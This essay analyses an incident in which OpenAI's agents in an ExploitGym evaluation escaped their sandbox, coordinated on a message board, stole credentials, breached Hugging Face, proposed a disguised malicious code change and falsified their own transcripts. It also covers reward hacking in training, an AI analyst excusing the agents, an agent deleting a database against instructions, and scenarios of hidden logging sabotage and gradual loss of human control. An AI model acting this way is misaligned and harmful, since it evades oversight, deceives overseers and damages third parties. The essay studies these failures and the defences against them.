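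*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a fuller timeline that the company published later, covering about 17,600 actions in some 6,280 groups. Hugging Face's staff had recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside computer the agents had used as a base, and an AI model had deciphered most of the encrypted material. The staff concluded that the agents had accessed only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a related test.

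The repairs were conventional. Hugging Face closed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It had to diagnose the flaws before it could close them, but it could rebuild the machines without knowing everything the agents had done on them. It also began replacing other credentials as a precaution, so it did not have to establish whether the agents had taken each one.

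### When hosted models refuse the evidence

Hugging Face had first tried to analyse the log with leading commercial models, which run on their suppliers' computers. The suppliers' safety filters blocked the log because it was full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable.

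The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Hugging Face ran the model on its own systems, so the stolen credentials in the log never left them.

Facebook's engineers couldn't use their diagnostic tools in 2021 because the tools had stopped working. Hugging Face's first choice of tool was working normally, but its suppliers' rules excluded the job, which is one way a supplier can have power over an operator. Hugging Face recommends that others choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* similarly warns security teams not to assume that their tools will accept real attack material.

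Hugging Face could follow this advice more easily than most organizations because running AI models is its business. A hospital might not have the hardware or the staff. Open-weight models may also become harder to obtain. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* cites unnamed sources who said the US government was considering a ban on open-source models.

Hugging Face had to use a different model because of the refusals, but it still got its analysis. The episode is therefore stronger evidence that operators need a second tool than that they need the most advanced one.

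### How OpenAI learned that the agents were its own

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble for weeks, as OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report on the incident:

- **Late May:** an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they should not have been able to.
- **27 June:** a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it.
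- **5 July:** after an internal service crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline, rebuilt it and blocked the routes they had found.
- **7 July:** OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations. By the next day, agents had reached the internet again through a different flaw.

The repair of 5 and 6 July dealt with particular flaws but left the agents with the same reasons to look for others. It resembles the patches Weizenbaum described, which remove a symptom without reaching its cause. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the agents' message board or appreciate how much the communication mattered. The responders on 27 June had already identified the message board, but that knowledge had not reached the people who needed it. Winner described this kind of division among specialists, and a more capable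 diagnostic tool would not necessarily have fixed it.

OpenAI concedes that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some of the early signals could have led to a faster response (also quoted in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). That qualification is only partly fair. Alerts do look clearer once people know what followed, but no one needed hindsight to see on 5 July that agents had taken over a system they were only supposed to use.

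On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, another alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate an ExploitGym run. They found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored outside OpenAI, so on 20 July they asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials.

Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because it knew its attacker had taken them. It also recognised the name of one of OpenAI's servers and the outside account where the agents had stored the files. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail of the affair.

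So people identified the attacker by comparing two sets of records, a method that predates computers. The match also gave some independent support to Hugging Face's AI-assisted analysis, because OpenAI had found the same credentials and the same outside account in its own records.

### Three investigators and 1,300 transcripts

OpenAI also let outside researchers study what the agents had done and why. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what they found during three visits to OpenAI's premises, totaling six days. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

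They had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. *Humans can’t fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) compares the transcripts alone to about 10,000 novels. At one novel a day, reading that much would take about 27 years.

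The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also run roughly 5% of the agents involved in the attack. An unreleased research model had run nearly all the rest. The safety filters that had stopped Hugging Face also hindered this work until OpenAI provided access without them, which Wijk and colleagues call crucial. OpenAI also supplied the computing credits, worth roughly $400,000, but did not pay for the inquiry.

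The AI analysts produced well over a thousand pages, which the investigators then had to read. The investigators had asked them to search every transcript for each of twelve kinds of behaviour. For three of these, including attempts to evade security checks, the investigators did not have time to take in much of the final analysis. Albergotti quotes Greenblatt as having half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI.

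The investigators' understanding of the incident changed as they received more data. They began with about 80 transcripts and soon had about 285, but on their second visit they worked out that these covered only a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI later put the share at about 30%. On the third visit, with a nearly complete set, they found that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. They also learned that a word they had taken for a stage of one of the agents' projects was an agent's name.

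Wijk and colleagues tested the final set by choosing 100 messages at random and having an AI analyst look for the agent that wrote each one. It found the exact action behind 93 of them and the likely author of six more. They conclude that the agents in their transcripts wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages. If the true share were only 95%, a result this good would occur by chance about one time in 27, so the sample supports a figure above 95% but can't show how far above. The method let three people estimate how much evidence was missing without reading everything.

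OpenAI limited the inquiry in other ways. It set the dates covered, agreed seven questions with the other side, and could remove unpublished information from the report. Wijk and colleagues say they mention any removal that was important to their conclusions. Their remit did not include how the behaviour arose in training or how good OpenAI's own investigation was. A more independent inquiry would need stronger rights of access, which several people have proposed.

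### What the AI analysts got wrong

Wijk and colleagues caught some of their AI analysts' errors and think there were probably others that nobody caught. One analyst left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators took some time to notice. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

They also had evidence of how much a search could miss. On the second visit, an analyst tried to find out who had written 15 messages about the attack and identified three authors. OpenAI later searched the same transcripts more thoroughly and found six.

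Similarly, an early search for deception missed the falsified transcripts. A later search specifically for them found at least 96, about 7% of the total, but still missed some the investigators knew about from elsewhere. The investigators saw falsifications that were small and obvious tests, but they might have missed a more careful one. The AI analysts seem to have worked best when someone already knew what to ask, which is a weakness when investigating something new.

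The investigators' second concern was bias, as they found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a description that made the change look harmless. The AI analyst's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. The investigators asked a second AI analyst to review the case, and it suggested that the first might have been too harsh, partly because the agent had approval from "the board", meaning the message board where the other attacking agents had approved the plan.

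The second opinion made the account worse, as we would expect if the two analysts tended to make the same errors. Albergotti compares it to excusing a bank robber because the other robbers had approved the robbery. A model from another developer might have been less likely to make the same excuse, but its safety filters might have blocked the material, as happened at Hugging Face.

This kind of bias does not always favour the agents. Wijk and colleagues also worry that their AI analysts exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the attack was.

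The investigators' third concern was that GPT-5.6 Sol might have lied. It had cooperated with other agents in activity it recognised as forbidden, and reading about that cooperation might have made it more likely to protect those agents. The investigators noticed no lies, including in the case of the stolen credentials, but they are not confident they would have detected one, and their method offered no protection if the model had set out to mislead them.

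The investigators learned a great deal that they could support with messages and quotations from transcripts. Albergotti is therefore too harsh on their method when he concludes that the inquiry fell short as a real-world test of whether people can use AI to defend themselves against AI. People caught the example he finds most damning. But that example does show that the investigators' confidence should depend on how much they checked, and they could check only a small part.

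### Why did the agents do it?

Hugging Face inferred from the agents' actions that they wanted to steal the solutions to their test tasks. OpenAI likewise says the agents tried to cheat by finding solutions.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn more about how the scoring worked, rather than to steal answers. Within hours of starting to cooperate, the agents had already found a way to produce the correct answer to any of the tasks. But they believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it, and would fail them for cheating. OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so a mistaken belief seems to have driven much of the attack.

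Wijk and colleagues' account of what the agents were looking for deserves more weight than Hugging Face's, because they could read the agents' written reasoning. Hugging Face had only a record of actions, and an agent looking for answers might take the same actions as one looking for information about the scoring. The difference matters for prevention, because moving the answers somewhere safer would do little to stop agents that already had them.

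OpenAI looked for deeper causes in both the evaluation and how it had trained its models. No model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%), and some of these were probably impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, compared with the roughly 22% expected if difficulty had made no difference. Agents were also more likely to use the message board when OpenAI gave them longer to work on a task.

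OpenAI then reviewed millions of records from training and testing, and found that training had sometimes rewarded similar behaviour. For example, one agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It got access to the original, copied it and was rewarded. Similar cheating became more common over the training runs that contributed to the research model.

This explanation is persuasive, but it rests on patterns that OpenAI found after the event. Rerunning the evaluation without the unsolved tasks and counting how many agents still misbehaved would directly test part of it. Wijk and colleagues could not run experiments on the research model because OpenAI had deactivated it and blocked even its own researchers from using it. That was a sensible way to contain the model, but it made the cause harder to confirm.

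In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its commercial coding product could reduce attacks on infrastructure during ExploitGym to less than 1% of their previous rate. As with the change to ChatGPT's system prompt in 2025, a remedy like this can work even if nobody has established which part of the training was at fault.

### Did people lack time or ability?

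Wijk and colleagues say that a similar inquiry would have been "completely infeasible" in the same time without AI. They also believe a reasonable human researcher, with similar instructions and enough time, would have avoided most of their AI analysts' errors and written more useful reports. If they are right, the inquiry needed AI because people lacked the time to do it, even though the AI analysts showed poorer judgement.

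Labor costs explain their choice. If a researcher took eight hours to read each of Albergotti's 10,000 novels, reading them all would take 80,000 hours. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid, that would cost $12 million, 30 times as much as the computing credits. In practice, people would not read everything. OpenAI used a simple text search to find most of the transcripts in the final set, and human readers could have started with a random sample of those.

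The incident therefore supports one version of the repair claim, that no team can do the work in the time available, but only for diagnosis. Hugging Face and OpenAI made repairs that any security team would recognise. The evidence counts against the strongest version, that no team of people could ever do the work, because people understood the agents' messages and reasoning once they had enough context, and corrected the AI analysts when checking their work.

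Wijk and colleagues left some questions unanswered, such as why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. But they had only six days and no direct access to OpenAI's systems, so this is little evidence of a limit on human understanding. They also believe that people would have made fewer errors than the AI analysts, but this is an expert opinion that they did not measure. Researchers could test it by having people read a few dozen transcripts in full and comparing their accounts with the AI analysts'.

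The time available also depended partly on people's choices. OpenAI first allowed two days for the inquiry, then invited the investigators back twice, and each visit substantially changed what they knew. With a few more weeks, they could probably have read the three neglected searches.

During the attack itself, however, the agents set the pace. In under 13 hours, over a weekend, they went from running commands on one of Hugging Face's machines to having administrator access across several groups of machines. No team could have reconstructed their actions fast enough to keep up. Hugging Face was still able to shut them out on 13 July, a week before anyone knew whose agents they were.

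OpenAI has since adopted a rule that relies less on quick diagnosis. Staff are expected to pause any activity that triggers one of the monitoring system's most serious alerts, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. On 27 June, the responders correctly traced the alert to an ExploitGym evaluation and let the evaluation continue, so this kind of rule might have helped more than a faster diagnosis.

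## How does dependence on machine repair weaken human control?

OpenAI's new rule works because pausing a test disrupts the company fairly little. A hospital cannot go without its patient records as easily. If it relies on machines to restore them, its managers may have full authority to reject a repair but need the records too urgently to do so.

An operator can depend on a repairer without losing control, just as a lorry driver who can't mend his own brakes still controls the lorry. But the operator may lose control if refusing a repair becomes too expensive, if the repairer is the only source of information about faults, if the company that supplies the repairer withholds it, or if the repairer makes a mistake that the system checking it also misses.

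### The price of refusing

Suppose a system is down, and a machine can repair it in 1 hour while the operator's staff would need 100. If the manager rejects the machine's repair, customers wait 99 hours longer.

She might still be right to reject it. Let q be the probability that the machine's repair is a bad one, and let L be the damage a bad repair would do, measured in hours of outage. If her staff's repair would certainly be sound, she should refuse only when

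q × L > 99

If a repair has a 10% chance of being bad, L must exceed 990 hours, or about 41 days without the service. If the chance is 1%, L must exceed 9,900 hours, more than a year. A careful manager would therefore approve nearly every repair.

The delay caused by refusing a machine's repair depends mainly on how quickly staff can do the work themselves. If staff need 100 hours and the machine needs one, refusing adds 99 hours. Making the machine ten times faster raises that only to 99.9 hours, but if staff lose practice and need 300 hours, refusing adds 299. Once machines are much faster than people, further increases in their speed add almost nothing to the pressure to accept their repairs, but a decline in people's skills adds a lot.

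The example also gives the manager only two choices, but most operators have more. If she can restore last week's version in two hours, refusing the repair delays recovery by one hour and leaves her without whatever the old version lacks. Testing the repair on a copy of the system for three hours delays recovery by three hours. AWS could even switch off its faulty DNS programs after the 2025 outage because it still had engineers who understood the records.

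Leaving a faulty system running can cost more than switching it off. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) puts the loss at more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. Switching the system off without any diagnosis would have cost much less. Refusing a machine's repair is hardest when people need the service every hour and a bad repair would do no visible harm at first.

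### Hearing about faults only from the repairer

An operator can't reject a bad repair if she never learns of it. When one system watches for faults, repairs them and writes the report, the operator knows only about the faults the system detects.

Barrett and colleagues describe a scenario in which an AI model that maintains a company's computing infrastructure changes the logging rules so that some activity goes unrecorded. The service still does its job, so every functional test passes. In their words, "logging gaps are by definition invisible to the logging system". They were considering deliberate sabotage, but an honest mistake would leave the same gap. They think the damage might take months or years to appear.

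Tests that a system writes for its own repairs are little help in checking them. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, points out that a test suite from the same process that wrote the code inherits that process's assumptions. The tests can confirm that the program fits those assumptions, but the assumptions may be wrong.

Operators can also learn about faults from the people affected. Users noticed that Claude's answers had got worse in August 2025, which Anthropic's own evaluations had not detected, and people could see without a monitoring system that CrowdStrike's update had crashed their computers. Such reports protect operators well against faults that quickly annoy or hurt someone, but much less against faults in backups, audit trails and safety margins, which can go unnoticed for years until someone needs them. In another of Barrett and colleagues' examples, a model helps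 to set the limit on how hard a robot may press against something, and the limit ends up 5–10% above the range that tests have shown to be safe. In a laboratory this looks like ordinary variation between experiments, and it matters only when someone copies the setting into a robot that works beside people.

### When the supplier withholds the repairer

An operator that depends on a machine repairer also depends on the company that supplies it. That company might raise its price, go out of business, obey a government order, or refuse a particular job, as happened when safety filters blocked work on Hugging Face's attack log.

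The cost of refusing a repair is a rough measure of the supplier's power. Suppose an outage costs the operator $10,000 an hour, and a repair that takes a machine one hour would take 99 hours longer without it. Refusing the machine's help would then cost the operator $990,000, so a supplier with no competitors could charge almost that much for the repair.

Competition greatly limits what a supplier can charge for a repair. If a second supplier's machine can do the repair in three hours, switching adds two hours, which cost the operator $20,000. The first supplier can then charge only about $20,000 more than the second. Competition is the strongest reason to think that dependence on machine repair need not give power to a single company.

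Relying on a second machine assumes that it is ready to start. An operator that has never given a rival access to its systems, or tried the rival's product on a real fault, may spend most of the outage arranging access and testing. Competition also works better against high prices than against a refusal that all suppliers share. If they all refuse because they apply similar safety filters or obey the same law, the operator gains nothing by switching. Hugging Face could avoid the filters by running its own model, but Wijk and colleagues relied on OpenAI for the AI analysts they used to investigate OpenAI's agents.

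Evidence that suppliers use this power is still limited. To call it a loss of control, we would need to see an operator with no alternative, and Hugging Face had one.

### Two checkers that miss the same fault

An operator worried about a faulty repairer can have a second system check the repairs, but this helps less if the second system tends to make errors on the same repairs as the first.

Suppose each of two checkers misses a given fault with probability p. Let ρ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the checkers always miss the same faults. The probability that both miss a fault is

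p² + ρp(1 − p)

The p² is the answer for independent checkers. The rest is the covariance, the extra probability that comes from their tendency to fail together. With p = 0.1:

| Correlation (ρ) | Calculation | Chance that both miss | Missed out of 1,000 faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 + 0 | 1% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 + 0.045 | 5.5% | 55 |
| 1 | 0.01 + 0.09 | 10% | 100 |

In the last row, the second checker has added nothing, because one checker alone would also have missed 100.

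Checkers can have correlated errors without copying each other, because some faults are harder for all of them to spot. Suppose one fault in five is hard to spot, and each checker misses half of the hard faults and none of the easy ones. Each checker then misses 10% of all faults. Two checkers would both miss a quarter of the hard faults, or 5% of all faults, which is five times the 1% expected if their errors were independent. Adding a third checker of the same kind would lower the share missed to 2.5%, compared with 0.1% for three checkers with independent errors.

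Ghanem applies this reasoning to AI models that write software, defend it and test it. Engineering standards have long treated a reviewer as independent if it belongs to a separate organisation with its own managers and money. Two such organisations may now license the same model, or models trained on much the same public code, and so share its blind spots. He proposes measuring independence directly. The tester works out how often a checker misses faults made by the system it is supposed to check, then divides this by how often it misses faults from elsewhere. If an AI reviewer misses 30% of the faults in another model's code but only 10% of faults that someone planted separately, the ratio is 3. A ratio of 1 would mean the two were independent. (The corresponding ratios for the three rows of the table are 1, 5.5 and 10.)

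Some evidence suggests that AI models fail together. Ghanem describes an experiment by Ron, Baudry and Monperrus in which coding agents running 23 different models wrote 48 versions of the same program. Many versions failed on the same inputs, especially where the specification was difficult or ambiguous. Taking a majority vote among three versions cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131, so using different models helped a lot but did not remove the problem. In a larger experiment by Nogueira and colleagues, voting among five programs from different models gave less than half the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently. Both experiments come from preprints that have not yet been peer reviewed. Goel and colleagues found that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable, which makes checking the best models with other very good ones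 less promising.

None of these experiments measured whether models fail together across writing, defending and testing, and Ghanem calls that a hypothesis. He also reports that automatic systems found 54 of 63 planted security flaws without human help in the final of a 2025 competition run by DARPA, a US defence research agency. Judges accepted the systems' patches for 68% of the flaws they found. The systems also found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and patched 11 of them.

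When models certify one another's repairs, their operator has no list of planted flaws to check whether they missed any. Adding more models won't help if they all check against a specification that is wrong. If the specification for a drug pump allows a dangerous dose, every model that checks against it will approve a pump that delivers one.

Human reviewers are not automatically independent either. In an older experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 programs that people wrote separately failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. Ghanem expects a person and a model to share fewer errors than two models would, though his evidence is indirect. A reviewer who reads the model's verdict before looking at the repair may lose much of this advantage.

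### How much control do operators lose?

Barrett and colleagues give the clearest account of how an operator could lose control without any hostile system. They were reviewing a safety case, a structured argument that a product is safe enough to use, in which Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was incapable of causing severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. The reviewers looked for ways in which harm could happen anyway, and one of them needs no secret aims:

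1. Teams use a model for low-risk jobs such as writing tests and documentation.
2. The model does well, so they give it more freedom and check less of its work.
3. It takes over tasks that senior engineers used to do.
4. Eventually it writes most of the new software, and the staff no longer understand the result well enough to recognise a fault.

The reviewers call this functional loss of control and consider it "highly plausible" unless a company has robust oversight, while they rate deliberate sabotage by a model as having low to moderate plausibility. These ratings are the judgement of six people who each worked about one day a week for three months and had little contact with DeepMind. They argue mostly from other industries, where even organisations with long experience of dangerous work have slowly relaxed their precautions. They did not observe any loss of understanding among DeepMind's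 engineers.

Sienicki and Sienicki judge whether dependence has gone too far by asking whether people could take back in practice what they have delegated. They ask this because an organisation may keep the legal authority to stop a system and physical access to it, yet have no workable way to carry on without it.

An operator has to ask whether individual repairs can be undone and whether the organization can return to human repair. Ghanem recalls a 2025 incident in which an AI coding agent deleted a live database despite instructions not to change anything. The deletion turned out to be reversible because there was a stored copy of the data. But an operator who can undo any repair within minutes might still need two years to rebuild the maintenance team required for human repair.

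A two-year delay would be a serious loss of control in an emergency, but not a permanent one. Sienicki and Sienicki insist on this distinction, and say that retained expertise and independent fallback systems can make stopping less costly. Their test is useful because it replaces a vague worry with a question about time and money. It doesn't set a maximum acceptable delay, which is presumably different for a payroll system and a power grid.

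Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that small improvements in AI can erode people's influence over the economy, culture and the state without a sudden takeover, because AI replaces human work and thought. Voting and consumer choice may then count for less, and so may the subtler influence people have because society relies on their participation (*Position*, the paper's machine-learning conference version).

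People who repair a system have some influence over how it is used. A government that needs hundreds of technicians to keep a surveillance system running, for example, has to keep them willing to work on it, because they can strike, resign or talk to a journalist. If machines do the repairs, the government can keep the system running even when the technicians object. People may not notice the loss of this check on government power, because nobody designed it.

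This argument depends on the trend continuing. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while people could still do most repairs, they would keep much of their influence.

### A model of why people might give up their independence

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, use an evolutionary model to ask how much independence from AI people would keep. People in the model either maintain the ability to manage without AI or rely on it:

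- Independence costs a fraction c of a person's offspring in every generation.
- With probability F in each generation, AI fails. Only independent people then have any offspring.

Suppose a fraction f of a group is independent. In a normal generation the group's size is multiplied by 1 − cf, and in a failure by f(1 − c). Growth compounds from one generation to the next, so natural selection favours the group with the highest average logarithm:

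F log[f(1 − c)] + (1 − F) log(1 − cf)

Setting the slope of this expression to zero gives f = F/c, or 1 if F is greater than c. If independence reduces a person's offspring by 30% and AI fails in 12% of generations, selection favours a group in which 40% of people are independent. If AI becomes more reliable and fails in only 3% of generations, that share drops to 10%.

Lo and Zhao also assume that people's power to penalise badly behaved AI systems is proportional to the average level of independence. In one of their examples, AI systems that behave well outgrow those that don't only if independence is above 40%. The level that is best for the group's own growth is 10%, so the group can have too little independence to keep control even though nobody has made a mistake or decided to hand over power.

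The model's assumptions are very different from how a maintenance department works. The model treats independence as an inherited trait, runs over human generations, and assumes that a single failure leaves anyone who relied on AI childless. Companies can change their policies within a budget cycle and learn from others' disasters. Lo and Zhao present their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

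I think the argument holds without the biology, for ordinary economic reasons. A company that keeps engineers in reserve pays for them every year and benefits only in the rare year when the machines fail. The more reliable the machines become, the harder it is to justify the expense. If other people would bear part of the losses from a failure, the company will keep fewer engineers than those people would want.

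### Is this different from trusting a doctor?

People already depend on experts whose work they cannot check. Few patients could find a mistake in a surgeon's plan, and few passengers could inspect an aircraft engine, but we don't usually say they have lost control of their lives. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* lists a similar objection to the idea that people will lose control to more competent machines. The objection is that people already own software far better than they are at many tasks, and this does not generally seem to have disempowered them.

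The same page quotes an analogy by Ajeya Cotra that supports the opposite conclusion. In it, an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to choose an adult to run it. He has no adult on his side, and he can't tell from interviews or references which candidates are honest.

A patient who knows as little about surgery as the child knows about business can still ask another surgeon, and licensing boards and courts can call on surgeons to judge the first one's work. An operator that relies on machine repair is like the patient as long as somebody competent and independent can check the repairs. If the only available judges were models with the same blind spots as the repairer, the operator would be more like the child. People can still check most repairs to software and many repairs to AI models, so the comparison with doctors is a strong objection to the claim that operators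 have already lost control, but it is less reassuring about systems that no person can judge.

A related objection is that people will keep control through ordinary institutions, such as contracts, courts, insurers and regulators, without having to understand every repair. Ghanem argues that people still need to decide what a system should do, answer for it, and be able to stop it. None of this involves approving individual repairs. The European Union's AI Act similarly requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively and to intervene or halt them.

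Sienicki and Sienicki argue that people who rely on being able to intervene need enough information to recognise a problem, enough time to respond, and a workable way to stop the activity. A law can require all three without ensuring that people have them. Institutions often provide them, and aircraft accident investigators exist for this reason. But if the operator, its auditor and its regulator all use the same family of models to examine a repair, their three approvals may provide little more assurance than one.

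Finally, AI systems depend on people to maintain their power supply and cooling and to replace failed hardware. Fixing the Facebook and CrowdStrike outages required people on site. Butler expected machines to treat people kindly because of this dependence.

Lo and Zhao put Butler's idea into their model, in which a group of AI systems that share weights or equipment can all fail at once and people then restore some of them. In the model, dependence on people isn't enough to make selection favour helpful machines. People must also restore the helpful ones in preference to the others, and the machines must not be too good at restoring themselves. Suppose such a failure happens in 2% of AI generations, being helpful uses 10% of a system's resources, and people always identify the helpful systems correctly but give them no other reward. Selection then favours some helpfulness only while the machines'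 own capacity for restoration is below about a fifth of people's. Butler's reassurance could therefore fail long before machines could do without people.

People who control the electricity also have to be willing to cut it off. If a hospital's technicians shut down the system that repairs its records, the hospital has to wait for its own staff to do the repairs. In the earlier example, that would mean another 99 hours without the records.

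## What would keep people able to repair the systems they depend on?

The 99 extra hours are based on the assumption that the hospital's staff are slow and have no fallback. An operator can work on both problems in advance. It can also arrange to get fault reports from a source other than the repairer, and to check repairs that its staff could not have devised.

### An earlier version that still runs

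A manager who can restore last week's version in two hours is in a position to refuse a doubtful repair. To make this possible, the operator has to keep the old program, its settings and a copy of the data. For an AI model, the operator also needs the old weights and enough hardware to run them. The operator has to practise too, by moving some real work to the old version, timing the move and then moving the work back. The manager needs to know how long the move took when she decides whether to refuse a repair.

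Data is often the hardest part of returning to an old release. Suppose a new release of the hospital's records program splits each patient's address into a street and a town, while the old release expects a single line. Staff could retype a few addresses an hour after the change, but a month later there might be thousands of records that the old release cannot read. Programmers can avoid this by having the new release save addresses in both forms until nobody expects to go back, though this takes extra code and storage.

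Returning to an earlier version can work well. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o in 2025 took about a day and did not have to wait for a diagnosis. A fallback is much less useful if nobody has rehearsed it. The healthcare operator in Ferris and Bonilla's study could have learned from one trial restoration whether her backups were usable. Restoring an old version also brings back security holes that later versions closed, and it doesn't fix a fault that every version shares.

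### Practice with the AI switched off

The manager's position also gets worse if her staff slowly lose the ability to do the work. Drills can slow that decline, or at least reveal it. In a drill, someone plants a fault in a copy of the system, switches off the AI tools and asks engineers who don't know the cause to find it. If the organiser records how long they take, the operator can learn before an emergency that the time needed to find a fault has risen from, say, 100 hours to 300.

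Monthly one-day repair drills for ten engineers would take 120 days a year, or roughly half of one engineer's working time. In the earlier example, automation left each of ten engineers with one hard fault a year. Monthly drills would raise that to 13, including 12 practice faults.

The evidence that drills help is indirect. Facebook's "storm" exercises helped its engineers restart their data centres safely in 2021, but the engineers had practised restarting systems, not finding an unknown cause. Shen and Tamkin's debugging results suggest that practising without AI helps, but the participants were learning a new tool. An operator would want to see a trial comparing engineers who practise without AI with similar engineers who don't, and neither result provides that comparison.

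Staff will do most of their real work with the AI on, so some drills should leave it on and include a few wrong diagnoses among the right ones. An engineer who can find a fault in a day without help may still approve a bad repair after reviewing it for five minutes.

### Systems simple enough to diagnose

Kernighan's condition is that builders can repair what they build only if they work some margin below the limit of their skill. Nobody can measure that margin in advance for a whole system, but an operator can test for it one component at a time. Before accepting a component, the operator plants faults in a copy and gives an engineer who did not build it a day to find them. If she misses most of them, the operator sends the component back to be simplified. When an AI model wrote the code, getting a simpler version may take very little work.

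This measure protects the staff's understanding of the system, which Barrett and colleagues expect operators to lose as a model takes over more of the engineering. It may also help models that do repairs. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, eight of the eleven models did worse on the service with 41 components than on the one with 11. The two services had different mixes of faults, though, so size may not be the reason.

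An operator who follows this rule gives up some performance. A simpler program may need more servers or lack a feature that a rival offers. The rule also can't be applied to a trained model, because nobody knows how to build a capable one out of parts that an engineer could diagnose in a day. The operator can only keep the software around the model simple and limit what the model is allowed to change.

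### Records that the system cannot rewrite

An operator who hears about faults only from the repairer needs another source of information. One remedy is to record each event on a separate computer, where the system under investigation can add entries but not change or delete them.

Fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from pieces of text, make tampering with the log easier to detect. Almost any change to the text produces a different code. Each log entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it, so if someone alters entry 50, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in entry 51. An intruder with full control of the log could recalculate every later fingerprint, so the operator regularly sends the latest one to an outsider, who can then show that the history has changed.

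The fingerprints show only that nobody altered an entry after it was written, not that the entry was true or that the log covers everything. If an agent writes its own log, it can enter a false account of what it did, and the chain will preserve it. The agent's actions therefore have to be recorded outside the agent, for example by the network equipment that carries its requests.

The Hugging Face inquiry supports this measure because some of the agents had falsified parts of their transcripts, and the two companies identified the attacker by comparing records they had kept separately. METR's *Updates* lists a post of 6 October 2026 recommending that, as AI systems start to cover up misbehaviour, companies protect the tools they use to observe them as critical to security. The same page describes an exercise in which a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal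 monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, so the recorder also needs testing and repair.

For keeping complete records of what systems do, privacy is a much bigger obstacle than the cost of storage. Privacy rules already hampered Anthropic's engineers in August 2025. A hospital that permanently recorded everything its systems did would also be storing its patients' private information permanently.

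### A second repairer

An operator can also keep a repairer built by a different developer, ideally one it runs on its own machines. This reduces both the first supplier's power and the risk of correlated errors.

Hugging Face was able to use GLM-5.2 to process its attack log when the hosted models refused. The METR and Redwood inquiry shows the risk of using a model closely related to the system under investigation. *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, in The Indian Express, reports that Hjalmar Wijk's main complaint about the inquiry's AI analysts was that their work was "very credulous". Nobody repeated the work with an unrelated model, so we don't know how much of the credulity came from the models being related. The experiments Ghanem describes suggest that using different models helps, but only partly.

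The second repairer will be useful in an emergency only if it regularly works on real faults without seeing the first one's conclusions. This requires hardware, staff time and a second set of access credentials, which an attacker could steal. A model that operators can run themselves may also be weaker than the best commercial one, but it may still be more useful if it is available when needed and the stronger model refuses the task.

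### Repairs that come with a proof

All of these measures leave someone, or something, to judge whether a repair is right. For some software there is a way to check a repair that relies on neither the staff's understanding nor another AI model's opinion:

1. People write a specification, an exact statement in mathematical language of what the program must do.
2. An AI system writes the repair, together with a proof that the repaired program meets the specification.
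3. A program called a proof checker goes through the proof and confirms that every step follows from the rules of logic.
4. The operator installs the repair only if the proof passes.

Proof checkers can be very small. Some checkers for a system called Metamath are a few hundred lines long, which one person can read in an afternoon. The checker rejects a false step even if the AI system is dishonest or nobody can follow its proof. Rice's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the AI system has to find a proof for only one program, and the operator refuses the repair if it doesn't find one.

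The fault behind AWS's October 2025 outage is the sort that suits this method. The specification might require that no Enactor replaces a newer plan with an older one. The outage required two Enactors to act in an unlucky order. Tests might miss that order because they can try only some of the possible ones, whereas a proof would have to cover them all.

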